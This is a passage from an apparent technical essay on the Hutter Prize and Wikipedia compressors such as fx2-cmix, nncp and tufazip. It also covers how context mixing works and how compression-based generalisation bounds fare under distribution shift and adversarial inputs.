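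By the standards of the previous section, this is a clear success. The group had found the process that generated the data, and 14 bytes must be close to the shortest possible description. The method failed on the hidden file L, which was also pseudo-random but used a different seed. Since the program tries so many seeds, the new one was presumably outside its range. G7-V10 still came fourth of all compressors by total size on the sixteen files.

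Ribeiro and colleagues also identified the programs with the best trade-offs between size and speed, and these differed between the public and hidden files. They then ran six of the submissions on four large files from outside the contest: a human genome, a computer science bibliography, an archive of photographs and a map of Portugal. The table gives the average number of bits per byte that some of the programs needed.

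| Program | Sixteen contest files | Four outside files |
|---|---|---|
| G7-V10 | 4.557 | 4.722 |
| G5-V25 | 4.806 | 4.725 |
| G9-V1 | 4.823 | 4.565 |
| gzip | 5.326 | 4.915 |

The two columns come from different data, so only the ranking within each column is meaningful. G7-V10 ranks first on the contest files, but in the outside test it does slightly worse than even the old compressor bzip2, which scores 4.695. G9-V1, which learns as it reads and combines many small predictors, rises from third on the contest files to first in the outside test, where it also beats all the established programs tested. This is good evidence for Hutter's view that programs that learn from the data also compress other data well, though the outside test did not include the slow, high-end compressor paq8px.

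Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the submissions are not merely tuned to the contest data, but their own figures show an exception. G1-V22 uses classifiers, trained in advance on sample data, to choose a method for each file. It compressed the bibliography to 5.27 bits per byte, while gzip compressed it to 1.63. On the photographs it used 9.63 bits per byte, so the archive was a fifth larger than the original. G1-V22 also learned from data, but it did so before it was run on these files, and it chose poor methods for them.

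### Gwern's proposal to score the future

In *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that the rule about program size has cut the contest off from modern AI, though he grants that it is an elegant defence against memorisation. If one model is a terabyte larger than another and saves an extra 0.01 bits per byte of text, the larger model breaks even only after 800 terabytes, because a terabyte is eight trillion bits. It cannot win on a one-gigabyte file, however capable it is. After twenty years, Gwern sees almost no influence of the prize on mainstream AI, apart from the use of enwik8 and enwik9 as convenient benchmarks.

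Hutter's partial answer is that a network can learn while it compresses, and then only its short source code counts. Large networks have set records on enwik8 and enwik9 this way, but on enwik9 they are too slow for the prize. Faster hardware alone would probably not change much, since nncp leads Mahoney's unrestricted ranking by only a small margin. The size of the file may be a tighter constraint than the time limit, because a network that starts untrained and reads one gigabyte gets very little of the training that makes large models good.

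Gwern would let contestants train on anything available, then score their frozen models on text written after submission, which the models could not have memorised. Every month, the organisers would run the models with a fixed amount of computation and measure how well they predict new edits to Wikipedia, perhaps after removing vandalism. The task would also require more knowledge of the world, since a good model has to anticipate which articles will grow and which facts will go out of date.

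The second half of the proposal would give all entrants the current champion's predictions. Anyone could match the champion by copying them, and an entry's score would be the number of bits it saved compared with the champion. A larger model that made the same predictions as the champion would score zero.

Testing on new edits meets Hutter's main objections to test sets, since future text cannot leak and rarely duplicates old text. However, it does not account exactly for model size, and relies instead on the date of the text and the computing budget. It also tests only one kind of change. New edits describe new events, but they come from the same website and follow the same conventions, so a model could do well on them and badly on legal contracts or text messages. Each month's edits are a clean test only once, because the following year's models will have trained on them.

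## What the record-holding Wikipedia compressors do

How well a record-setting program would compress other text depends on where its savings on enwik9 come from. All eight programs that have won the Hutter Prize use context mixing, which combines the predictions of many small models. The method itself includes no knowledge of English or Wikipedia. Entrants have spent twenty years adding that knowledge and making their programs fast enough to meet the time limit.

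### Context mixing, bit by bit

A context-mixing program predicts one bit at a time, so each prediction is a single number, the probability that the next bit is a 1. Predicting bits instead of whole bytes loses nothing, because the probability of a byte is the product of the probabilities of its eight bits.

Each small model bases its prediction on a different context, meaning some part of the text so far. One model may use the last three bytes, and another the current word and the one before it. Each model looks up which bits followed the same context earlier in the file and uses them to calculate a probability for the next bit. The log of a run of *fx2-cmix*, which holds the prize record, lists 461 models.

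To combine the predictions, the program first applies the logistic transform to each probability $p_i$, which gives the natural logarithm of the odds:

$$s_i=\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

A probability of 0.5 becomes 0, while 0.9 becomes 2.20 and 0.999 becomes 6.91. The program multiplies each $s_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results and reverses the transform:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_i w_i s_i}}$$

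If two models give 0.9 and 0.6, each with a weight of one half, the transformed values are 2.197 and 0.405, the weighted sum is 1.301, and the combined prediction is 0.786. A plain average would be 0.75. The gap widens when one model is nearly certain and the other has no information and gives 0.5. A prediction of 0.5 adds zero to the weighted sum whatever its weight, but it would pull a plain average towards 0.5.

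The arithmetic coder then encodes the actual bit using the combined prediction. In the example a 1 costs 0.35 bits and a 0 costs 2.22 bits. Before moving on, the program corrects the weights. If $y$ is the bit that occurred and $\eta$ is a small learning rate, the new weights are

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i+\eta\,(y-p)\,s_i .$$

With $y=1$ and $\eta=0.02$, the weight of the model that gave 0.9 rises from 0.5 to 0.5094, and the weight of the other model rises to 0.5017. If the same two predictions came up again, the mix would be 0.790. If the bit had been 0, the weights would have fallen to 0.4655 and 0.4936, and the mix to 0.773. This rule is gradient descent on log loss: it moves the weights in the direction that most quickly reduces the code length of the bit just coded. As in any online code, the decompressor makes the same corrections, so the archive doesn't have to store the weights.

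Real programs keep many sets of weights and select among them by context, so a model of table columns can have a high weight inside tables and a low one elsewhere.

Mahoney developed the method in a series of programs called PAQ. The first, in 2001, averaged its models' predictions with fixed weights, and paq6 made the weights adaptive in 2003. By February 2006, paq8f used a small neural network to combine the predictions, and this version became the baseline for the prize.

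### The awards

Hutter has awarded the prize eight times, four times for enwik8 and four for enwik9. The sizes below follow the prize's rules, so the enwik9 totals include the compressor's size.

| Date | File | Program and author | Total bytes | Gain | Euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2006 | enwik8 | paq8hp5, Alexander Rhatushnyak | 17,073,018 | 6.8% | 3,416 |
| May 2007 | enwik8 | paq8hp12, Rhatushnyak | 16,481,655 | 3.5% | 1,732 |
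| May 2009 | enwik8 | decomp8, Rhatushnyak | 15,949,688 | 3.2% | 1,614 |
| November 2017 | enwik8 | phda9, Rhatushnyak | 15,284,944 | 4.17% | 2,085 |
| May 2021 | enwik9 | starlit, Artemiy Margaritov | 115,352,938 | 1.1% | 9,000 |
| July 2023 | enwik9 | fast-cmix, Saurabh Kumar | 114,156,155 | 1.04% | 5,187 |
| February 2024 | enwik9 | fx-cmix, Kaido Orav | 112,578,322 | 1.38% | 6,911 |
| September 2024 | enwik9 | fx2-cmix, Orav and Byron Knoll | 110,793,128 | 1.59% | 7,950 |

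The total payout of 29,945 euros on the Hutter Prize page covers the first seven awards but not the eighth. Margaritov's award of 9,000 euros is more than 1.1% of the fund, presumably because Hutter had eased the target that year.

At the end of April 2026 the page still listed fx2-cmix as the latest winner. Ibrahim Marcouch's newer program, cmix-lex, builds on fx2-cmix, and *cmix-obias* extends cmix-lex. Neither seems to have won an award so far.

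### Knowledge of English

Before the prize began, some PAQ programs already replaced common English words with short codes from a dictionary. Adding such a dictionary to paq8f, which produced paq8g, shrank the enwik8 archive by 472,313 bytes but enlarged the decompressor by 770,496 bytes, so their combined size increased.

Rhatushnyak made a much smaller dictionary, fitted to enwik8, and then kept rearranging it. His first four versions contain exactly the same words in different orders. Early on, most of the list was alphabetical. Later versions put words with related meanings or shared endings next to each other, and sorted the 80 most frequent words into types such as pronouns and prepositions. The order matters because neighbouring words get similar codes. If the codes for all the pronouns begin with the same bits, a program that predicts a pronoun can assign those bits a high probability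 before it has to distinguish "he" from "they".

Mahoney isolated this effect by recoding enwik8 with the successive dictionaries and compressing the results with ppmonstr, which is not in the PAQ family. The text and dictionary together compressed to 18,403,267 bytes with the alphabetical list and 18,278,534 bytes with paq8hp4's grouped list. The grouped list takes up 26,400 more bytes when compressed, but it saves 151,133 bytes on the text. The net gain of 0.7% comes from a classification of English words that the program is given and does not have to learn.

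The dictionary has hardly changed in size since paq8hp5, which had 44,880 words in 411,681 bytes. fx2-cmix loads 44,515 words from a file of 411,996 bytes.

fx2-cmix adds a little grammar. It has a stemmer, a routine that strips endings so that "compressed" and "compressing" both count as "compress". The stemmer also recognises types of words, including articles, conjunctions and adpositions (words like "of" and "under"). The program keeps four running lists of recent words. One contains every word of the current sentence, and another leaves out articles, conjunctions, adpositions and some adverbs. For "the capital of the province", the filtered list contains only "capital" and "province", so a model that uses the word before "province" gets "capital" instead of "the". Orav and Knoll credit the new word types with large improvements, but fx2-cmix changed many things at once, and we can't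 tell from the totals alone how much each contributed to its 1.59% gain.

### Knowledge of Wikipedia

According to Orav's notes, *fx-cmix* uses contexts taken from the layout of a Wikipedia page. The program parses tables, columns, lists, links, quotations, brackets and templates (the boxes and notices that many articles share). Inside a table, it can use the column as context, which helps when a column holds only dates or population figures. It also turns some predictors on or off depending on whether it is inside a link or a bracket. In some cases, fx2-cmix also removes the words inside templates, tags and links from its word lists, so that the markup does not interrupt a sentence.

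The largest gain attributable to Wikipedia specifically comes from the order of the articles. Margaritov's starlit rearranges enwik9 before compressing it, so that similar articles follow one another. The statistics gathered from an article about one chess opening then help the program predict the next, because they are still recent and still in its memory.

The effect shows up in cmix, Knoll's compressor, which recent prize winners build on but which is not designed to meet the prize's limits. In August 2021, Knoll released version 19, with improvements from starlit and from cmix-hp, his own prize entry that year. The total for enwik9 fell from 115.9 to 111.7 million bytes (3.6%), while the enwik8 archive shrank by only 345 bytes. Most of the gain on enwik9 probably comes from the new article order, since better language modelling would have helped with both files. But cmix-hp also had a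 larger memory for one of its models, which may matter more on a longer file.

For fx2-cmix, Orav and Knoll worked out a new order for the articles using a commercial language model, voyage-large-2-instruct. The model turned each article into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers representing its content. They reduced each list to a single number by a method that tends to keep similar articles close together, sorted the articles by that number, and divided them into clusters. They then restored the original order within each cluster. Finally, they moved pages such as image descriptions to the end by hand.

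The fx2-cmix compressor takes up 441,463 bytes, of which 140,332 are the program, 100,088 are the dictionary and 201,043 are a third file, which must be the list used to reorder the articles. The archive contains the program and the dictionary but not the list. Mahoney explains that starlit's decompressor restores the original order by sorting the titles alphabetically, and fx2-cmix's decompressor evidently doesn't need the list either. Reordering the articles therefore adds 201,043 bytes to the compressor's size under the prize's rules, but adds nothing to the size measured by Mahoney's Large Text Compression Benchmark, which does not count the compressor.

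A large pretrained model contributed to the current record, but its weights did not count toward the entry's size. The entrants found the pattern beforehand with outside help and included only the result in the compressor, even though Hutter counts the compressor's size to discourage this.

### Speed that buys bytes

Saurabh Kumar's fast-cmix, whose main novelty was speed, won a Hutter Prize award in 2023. In the announcement, *Saurabh Kumar's fast-cmix wins €5187 Hutter Prize Award!* (Bowery, 2023), Jim Bowery answers the complaint that this was "mere" optimisation. He argues that AI research favours methods that suit the available hardware, and that making a program faster on general-purpose processors may point towards better designs for future chips.

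Under a time limit, a faster program can run a larger model. fx2-cmix skips the weight update when the error is small, and it drops seven predictors of one type, six of another and three mixers, which leaves time for its more complex language models. Fifteen optimisations make cmix-obias 76% faster, and it uses the time saved to run a larger LSTM, a type of neural network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running memory.

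Kumar's case also shows that a record may contain little modelling. His archive is 113,746,218 bytes. Two years earlier, Knoll's cmix-hp had produced a slightly smaller one, at 113,712,798 bytes, but it never won the prize.

### What could carry over

Context mixing and the speed gains work on any file. The dictionary and the stemmer should help with most other English text, though a dictionary fitted to an encyclopaedia will lack some words found in a novel or a chat log. Neither helps with Chinese or DNA. The parsing of tables and links would carry over to other wikis and partly to web pages. Placing similar documents next to each other would help with almost any large collection, but each collection would need its own ordering.

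The general-purpose compressor paq8px, a member of the PAQ family, provides an estimate of how much of the compression depends on techniques made for Wikipedia. According to Mahoney, version 206 has no models specific to enwik9 and does not preprocess the file or reorder the articles. It still reduces enwik9 to 125.1 million bytes, compared with 322.6 million for gzip and 110.4 million for fx2-cmix. By this measure, 93% of what fx2-cmix saves over gzip can be achieved without anything made for Wikipedia. The comparison somewhat favors paq8px, which used 28 gigabytes of memory, nearly three times the prize's limit. paq8px also includes some code specific to English, and fx2-cmix took its stemmer from this branch of the family.

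The prize pays for improvements of one or two per cent among the strongest compressors, where material specific to one language or one file accounts for a large part of the gains. Specialisation alone is not enough to win. Durilca'kingsize works only on the benchmark files, yet it needs 127.8 million bytes, more than paq8px, although it finishes in 23 minutes while paq8px takes 81 hours.

Rhatushnyak's early programs show that tuning to one sample of Wikipedia carried over fully to the rest of it. He tuned the paq8hp series to enwik8 when that was the only file that counted for the prize, and Mahoney ran the same programs on enwik9. From paq8hp1 to paq8hp12, the enwik8 archive shrank by 6.7% and the enwik9 archive by 7.3%. Since enwik8 makes up only a tenth of enwik9, nearly all of the enwik9 gain came from articles outside enwik8.

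That result covers new articles from the same source, with the same style and markup. Nobody seems to have published a similar test of the enwik9 winners on newspapers, fiction or conversation. Such a test is possible, at least in part. For example, starlit applies its article order only to enwik9, and Mahoney could still compress enwik8 with the rest of the program.

### Neural networks on the unlimited benchmark

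Mahoney's benchmark shows how much further the same file can be compressed with far more computation. The totals below follow the benchmark's rules. Each time is for a single compression or decompression, and the times come from different machines.

| Program | Main predictor | Total bytes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| tufazip | Transformer | 105,388,353 | about a week, two GPUs |
| nncp v3.2 | Transformer | 107,261,318 | 67 hours, one GPU |
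| cmix v21 | context mixing with an LSTM | 108,244,767 | 173 hours |
| fx2-cmix | context mixing with an LSTM | 110,351,665 | 76 hours |
| paq8px v206 | context mixing with an LSTM | 125,099,359 | 81 hours |
| gzip | repeated strings | 322,630,796 | under 2 minutes |

Fabrice Bellard's nncp uses online coding with a neural network, so the archive contains none of the learned weights. The first version, from May 2019, used an LSTM and needed 125.8 million bytes. In 2021 Bellard switched to a Transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models. He chose its size so that a personal computer with one GPU could finish in a few days (Bellard, 2021, *NNCP v2*). The total fell to 112.3 million bytes in that version and to 107.3 million by October 2023. The Transformer in version 3 has 199 million parameters, which at 16 bits each would take up almost four times as much space as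 the archive.

nncp still led Mahoney's table in March 2026. On September 7, Tommy He of the company Tufa Labs submitted tufazip, which is 1.7% smaller than nncp and 4.5% smaller than fx2-cmix under the same rules. As He (2026), in *tufazip*, describes it, the program uses a Transformer with twelve layers and 163 million parameters as its only predictor. Like nncp, it learns as it reads.

By contrast, tufazip starts with a smaller model trained in advance. This model has 34 million parameters, compressed to 4.33 million bytes, or about one bit per parameter. The program copies the model's two trained layers until it has twelve, then updates each copy separately as it works through the file. Starting with trained layers saves bits on the early text.

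His program ranked second when he submitted it. According to Downing (2026), in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB with self-learning AI transformer*, a dozen hybrid compressors, none of which relies on a neural network alone, could beat its score by November 21. The leading program is therefore a hybrid, and combining different kinds of predictors, the principle of PAQ, still gives the smallest files even when GPUs are allowed.

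### The price of pretrained weights

Gwern argues that a very large model cannot win on a one-gigabyte file, and simple arithmetic supports this. The prize record is 110.8 million bytes for the compressed file and decompressor together, so a model whose weights took up more than that would lose even if it predicted every byte with certainty. At 16 bits per weight, the limit is about 55 million weights, while large language models have billions.

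Tsai (2026) tried to get the smallest total size from existing models without training them further. The compressed data alone was as small as 8.5% of the original, or about 85 million bytes, well below anything in the table. With the model included, the best total was around 18%, or 180 million bytes. The old file archiver 7zip does slightly better in one of its modes, with 179 million.

paq8px has an option to pretrain its text models on English word lists. On enwik9, this saves 77,062 bytes, but the compressed word lists take up 109,478 bytes, so the total gets larger. The pretrained weights in He's compressor take up 4.33 million bytes, so they have to shrink the archive by about 4% to break even. That is why he pretrained only two layers, with the rest learned from the file during compression.

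## What a code costs when the data change

A record on enwik9 is a code length for one file, and the same model may have a very different code length on other data. The training distribution, $P$, is the source of the data used to fit or select a model, and the test distribution, $Q$, is the source of the data the model is later used on. A distribution shift is any difference between $P$ and $Q$.

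On the test distribution, a model $M$ that has stopped learning has an average log loss of

$$H(Q,M)=H(Q)+D(Q\,\|\,M)$$

bits per symbol, which is the entropy of the new source plus the KL divergence. This holds for every $Q$, so prediction and compression still agree after a shift. What fails is the inference from one source to the other. Training makes $D(P\,\|\,M)$ small, but nothing in the formula ties $D(Q\,\|\,M)$ to it. To get from a short code on $P$ to a short code on $Q$, one needs a further premise about how the two sources resemble each other.

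The total can also be misleading because the entropy changes with the source. A compressor may need fewer bits per character for a long table of towns than for essays, even if its model fits the table worse. Comparing two models on the same data avoids this problem, since $H(Q)$ is then the same for both.

### Colour or shape

Suppose a sender must transmit one of two equally common labels, "accept" or "reject", for each of a series of objects that the receiver can already see. Most red objects and most round objects are labelled "accept", while most blue objects and most square objects are labelled "reject". In the training data, colour matches the label 95% of the time and shape matches it 90%, and their errors are independent.

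The colour model assigns a probability of 0.95 to the label that matches the colour. It uses 0.074 bits when that label is correct and 4.32 bits when it is wrong, so its training average is 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32 = 0.286 bits per label. The shape model, with a probability of 0.9, uses an average of 0.469 bits. At test, colour matches the label only 10% of the time, while shape still matches 90% of the time. The colour model's average rises to 0.10 × 0.074 + 0.90 × 4.32 = 3.90 bits per label.

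| Model | Bits per label in training | Bits per label at test |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 1 | 1 |
| Shape | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Colour | 0.286 | 3.90 |
| Colour and shape combined | 0.171 | 2.00 |

Counting the length of the model does not help, because both single-cue models take about the same number of bits to describe. Minimum description length therefore selects the colour model as soon as there are enough labels to show the difference. With 10,000 training labels, the colour model's code is about 1,830 bits shorter, and more data from the same source widens the gap. The combined model, which uses the correct training probability for each pair of cues, has the shortest training code, but its test code is twice as long as the code with no model.

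Colour is still informative, because a cue that is wrong 90% of the time is as useful as one that is right 90% of the time. A model that accounted for the reversal would need only 0.469 bits. The other 3.43 bits are the KL divergence, the extra code length caused by confident wrong predictions.

A much smaller shift is enough to change the ranking. The colour model falls behind the shape model once colour matches the label less than 90.7% of the time, down from 95%. At 78%, it compresses the labels no better than using no model, although guessing labels by colour would still be right 78% of the time. Log loss penalises confident mistakes more heavily than an error count does, because one such mistake cancels the bits saved by many correct predictions.

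### The guarantee for data from the same source

A short code supports a conclusion about new data if the new data come from the same source. Blumer and colleagues proved the first theorem of this kind in *Occam's razor* (1987). They showed that if an efficient method always finds a nearly shortest rule that fits all the observations, its rules will, with high probability, have a low error rate on new examples.

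Kearns and Vazirani give a proof in *Occam's Razor*, a chapter of their textbook on computational learning theory. It needs only two steps. Call a rule bad if its error rate is above $\varepsilon$. A bad rule gets $m$ independent examples all right with a probability of at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. Since at most $2^L$ rules have descriptions of $L$ bits, the chance that any bad rule among them fits all the examples is at most $2^L(1-\varepsilon)^m$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a rule of $L$ bits that fits everything therefore has an error rate of at most

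$$\frac{L\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

For a 100-bit rule that fits 10,000 examples, the error rate is below 0.74% with 99% confidence. The limit rises to 7% for a 1,000-bit rule and about 69% for a 10,000-bit rule, which is worse than tossing a coin. This is expected because a 10,000-bit rule is long enough to list all the labels.

The first step multiplies the same factor $1-\varepsilon$ once for every example, so it needs independent examples from a single distribution, and the error rate in the conclusion refers to that distribution. Kearns and Vazirani write that finding a short rule for a sample concerns "only the fixed sample before us". They find this notion unsatisfying because science should predict future observations as well as summarise past ones. The probabilistic assumptions connect the summary of past observations to the prediction of future ones.

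Most real rules make some errors in training. For these there is a square-root form, which covers any loss confined to a range of width $\Delta$. If $\hat R(h)$ is the average loss of rule $h$ in training and $R(h)$ is its expected loss on new data from the same source, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$R(h)\le\hat R(h)+\Delta\sqrt{\frac{L\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

If the rule "go by colour" takes 20 bits to describe and makes errors on 5% of 10,000 training examples, the bound puts its error rate below about 8% with 99% confidence. With a million examples, the margin above the observed error rate shrinks from 3 percentage points to 0.3. Yet the rule is wrong 90% of the time on the test data. This does not contradict the theorem, because the test data do not meet its condition.

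The theorem gives no reason to think that short rules are more likely to capture the real process and therefore survive a change of source. Its proof depends on choosing from a small set of rules fixed in advance, and short rules are only one example of such a set. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, shows this by numbering all possible rules and allowing only those whose number has the form $m^{m^m}$ for a prime $m$ no larger than the sample size. Most of these rules are enormously long and complicated, but there are so few of them that the same proof works just as well. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail and Louis, 2025) defends the relevance of such results to Occam's razor against some recent criticism, but it also describes its setting as constrained, with noiseless, independent and identically distributed samples.

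### Compression bounds for language models

For a long time, these bounds were useless for large neural networks, because the weights took up far too many bits for the amount of training data. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) obtained the first bounds that guarantee a language model does better than random guessing. They treated whole documents as the independent draws, since the words within a document depend on each other. They also had to compress the models so severely that the models produced ungrammatical text.

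Log loss posed another problem, because the number of bits needed to encode a token (a word or part of a word) grows without limit as the probability the model gives it approaches zero. Lotfi and colleagues mixed the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over all $V$ tokens, giving the uniform part a weight of $\alpha$, so that no token can take more than $\log_2(V/\alpha)$ bits. With 50,000 tokens and a weight of 1%, that limit is 22.3 bits, and the mixing adds at most 0.0145 bits to any token.

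A second paper, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024), treats each token as a data point, which makes the sample far larger. It gives bounds for Meta's LLaMA2 models with the weights rounded to about two bits each. The bound for the 7-billion-parameter version is 4.28 bits per token, compared with 14.97 for a uniform guess. Its weights take up about 14 billion bits, which is small next to the 1.2 trillion tokens in the dataset. The bound for the 70-billion-parameter version is looser, at 6.39 bits per token, because its weights take up ten times as much space.

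The larger sample comes with a narrower guarantee. The 2024 bound covers only redrawing the next token after contexts already in the dataset, and Lotfi and colleagues state that it does not cover data with different contexts. It therefore does not extend to new text in general, even from the same source. They argue that predicting the redrawn tokens still requires real generalisation, since many continuations are possible at most points in a text, especially at the start of a sentence.

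*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) later improved the bound and the way it changes with model size. The paper studied models trained on about twenty tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing. In an illustrative calculation, the bound adds about 2.6 bits per token to a training loss of about 2.9 bits. The bound gets tighter as models grow because the loss varies less and rounding the weights does less damage.

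*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the tightest bounds so far for models trained at this ratio, using a shorter way to describe a trained network. A "student" network generates candidate training samples from its own predictions, using random numbers that the receiver can reproduce. A "teacher" network, trained on real data, selects which candidate the student learns from. The code records only the number of the chosen candidate, which takes about $D(\text{teacher}\,\|\,\text{student})$ bits. If the two networks' predictions agree, almost any candidate will do and the record is very short. Unlike ordinary online coding, this method uses no bits to encode the unpredictable part of the training text.

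With this code, models trained at the same ratio take about one bit per parameter, and the figure falls as they get larger. At the same performance, a larger network takes fewer bits in total than a smaller one. A network with more parameters therefore need not be a more complicated hypothesis, contrary to an old objection. This also explains how generalisation can improve as models grow. However, the bound in Qiu and colleagues applies only to the student's loss on more data from the same collection, either filtered web text or small images, and not to the teacher's loss.

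Researchers now apply the same reasoning to other systems. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) measures the description length of a hypothesis by rounding its parameters and running them through a lossless compressor. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) studies AI research agents that compare many ideas on the same validation data. An agent must summarise its findings in a message of limited length, and a second procedure builds a model from that message alone. Few short messages exist, so this second model cannot have overfitted the validation data by much. If it performs as well as the agent's own model, that is evidence that the agent's model did not overfit much either. A short message that exploits colour would still pass this check, because colour is also predictive in the validation data.

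### When only the inputs change

A covariate shift is a change in how often the various inputs occur, while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. Here a guarantee can survive the change of source. Let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the probabilities of input $x$ in training and at test, and let $d(x)$ be the KL divergence between the true outcome probabilities for $x$ and the model's. The average of $d(x)$ is the excess log loss, meaning the number of bits the model pays above the unavoidable minimum. If $q(x)/p(x)$ is never more than $B$, then

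$$\sum_x q(x)\,d(x)=\sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,d(x)\le B\sum_x p(x)\,d(x).$$

The excess log loss at test is thus at most $B$ times the excess in training. This holds because $d(x)$ is never negative, so a saving on one input cannot offset an excess on another. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) calls this density ratio a central quantity in the study of covariate shift.

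The coloured objects illustrate the bound. In the training data, colour and shape point to different labels for 14% of objects. Suppose the test set contains only such objects, and colour and shape are as reliable on them as in training. The largest density ratio is then 1/0.14, or about 7.1. The colour model's excess over the combined model was 0.115 bits per label in training, so it can be at most 0.82 bits at test. The actual excess is 0.53 bits. The combined model has no excess in training or at test, but its code length still rises from 0.171 to 0.906 bits per label, because these objects are harder to predict even for the best possible model.

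For text, the ratio quickly becomes too large to be useful. If each word of a 1,000-word passage is 10% more probable under the new source than under the old one, the ratio for the whole passage is $1.1^{1000}$, a number with 42 digits. If the new source produces inputs that the old one never did, no finite $B$ exists.

A different assumption can rescue the guarantee in such cases. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) assumes that the true relation between input and outcome is one of the candidates that the learner considers. One of its examples is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of $d$ numbers. The training inputs lie on a sphere, and the test inputs lie on the same sphere moved a distance $r$ to the side. The two spheres share almost no points, so the density ratio is infinite.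 Even so, fitting the training data in the usual way gives an excess log loss at test that is, up to a constant and a logarithm, at most

$$\frac{d+r^2}{n}$$

with enough training examples $n$. Someone who has the right kind of formula can extrapolate with it. The difficulty is that a short training code does not show that the formula is of the right kind.

### When the outcomes change

A concept shift is a change in the relation between input and outcome. The colour example contains one, since the same red square calls for different odds in training and at test. For log loss, no bound of the previous type can exist. Imagine two possible test distributions with the same inputs, in which the outcomes for a given input are always "accept" in one and always "reject" in the other. The training data are the same in both cases, so the model is also the same. If it gives "accept" a probability of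 $m$, its average cost over the two cases is

$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac1m+\tfrac12\log_2\frac1{1-m}\ge 1.$$

If the old relation is equally likely to hold or reverse, the average code length is shortest when the model's probability $m$ is exactly one half, where it is one bit, the same as with no model. The average rises to 2.2 bits at $m = 0.95$ and 5 bits at $m = 0.999$. Confidence shortens the code for the training data but lengthens the code for data in which the relation reverses. One can reject the assumption that the two cases are equally likely, but the reason for expecting the old relation to continue must come from knowledge of the world, not from the code length.

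For plain error counts, where the loss is never more than 1, one can write down a bound with terms for each kind of change. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove that, apart from a term for sampling error, every rule $h$ in a given set satisfies

$$\text{error}_Q(h)\le\text{error}_P(h)+\tfrac12 d(P,Q)+\lambda.$$

Half of $d(P,Q)$ is the largest difference between how often two rules from the set disagree on training inputs and how often they disagree on test inputs. The term $\lambda$ is the smallest combined error on training and test data that any single rule in the set achieves.

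Suppose the set contains the rules "go by colour", "go by shape" and their opposites. The colour and shape rules disagree on 14% of the training objects and 82% of the test objects, a change of 0.68. The best single rule is shape, with an error rate of 10% on each source, so $\lambda$ is 0.20. For the colour rule, the bound is 0.05 + 0.68 + 0.20 = 0.93, and its true error rate on the test objects is 0.90.

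This result is unusually tight. One can also estimate the divergence term from unlabelled test objects, so the jump from 14% to 82% would be visible before anyone had checked a label. But the divergence does not show which rule has failed. The same bound gives 0.98 for the shape rule, which is still right 90% of the time. Only $\lambda$ depends on the test labels, and estimating it requires some of them. If $\lambda$ is large, no rule in the set does well on both sources, and Ben-David and colleagues conclude that there is then no hope of finding a good rule for the second source by training only on the first.

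In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove that several natural assumptions are not enough to let even a cleverer method do without the test labels. In one of their examples, the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. The odd-numbered points form the training set, all labelled 0, and the even-numbered points form the test set, all labelled 1. Each available rule gives one label to everything left of some threshold and the other label to everything right of it.

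No point occurs in both sets, so the relation between input and label has not changed for any point, and this counts as a covariate shift. The two sets are spread along the line in nearly the same way, and a threshold rule fits each of them perfectly, but the rule that fits the training set is wrong on almost every test point. The impossibility results hold for every algorithm that sees labelled training data and unlabelled test data. A popular remedy is to give more weight to training examples that resemble the test inputs, but this can make predictions much worse, and the training data don't show whether it will.

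### An opponent who picks the input

So far the test data came from some distribution, however unfavourable. An adversarial input is one that somebody chooses to make a particular model do badly. The simplest method is to toss a coin for each bit, which requires no knowledge of the model. By the counting argument, no lossless code can shorten more than a tiny fraction of strings by even a few bytes, so the compressor will almost certainly fail to shorten the resulting string by that amount.

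This need not lengthen the code by much. Mahoney points out that a compressor can use one extra bit to mark a file as stored uncompressed, so no file grows by more than that bit. With this safeguard, the colour model's code length at test would drop from 3.90 bits per label to just over 1. But the safeguard only works because the sender has the complete file and can check which version is shorter. A doctor or driver who must act on a prediction before the outcome is known cannot make that comparison.

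The counting argument is also too general to show that compression is a poor sign of intelligence, because people can't predict coin tosses either. An opponent does more harm by choosing inputs that another predictor could predict, such as objects of the wrong colour and the right shape. On these objects, which make up 4.5% of the training data, the colour model uses 4.32 bits per label and the shape model uses 0.15.

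A model can do badly on such inputs and still have a good average because they are rare in training. Suppose that a model's excess log loss is 0.01 bits per input on average. Then at most one input in a thousand from the training distribution can have an excess of 10 bits or more, but an opponent can take every input from that thousandth. If a group of inputs has a probability of one in a million, the same average allows an excess of up to 10,000 bits on each of them. In terms of the density ratio, picking only from a group with probability $\rho$ means that $B$ is at least $1/\rho$.

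An opponent who chooses the text can pick from about $2^{475}$ strings of 100 characters, given an alphabet of 27 symbols. If the entropy of English is around 1 bit per character, roughly $2^{100}$ of them account for most of what people write. Average log loss on English is almost no evidence of how well a model predicts the others. Most of those are gibberish, but they include passages in other languages, computer code in unusual notation and deliberately odd sentences that a person could still read.

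### Replies to the objection

Researchers who work on compression and generalisation generally accept the limits of their theorems, and the disagreement is over how much those limits matter in practice. Finzi and colleagues add that a bound on log loss for naturally occurring text may matter less than the quality of the text a model generates. When a model continues its own output, its context no longer comes from the training source.

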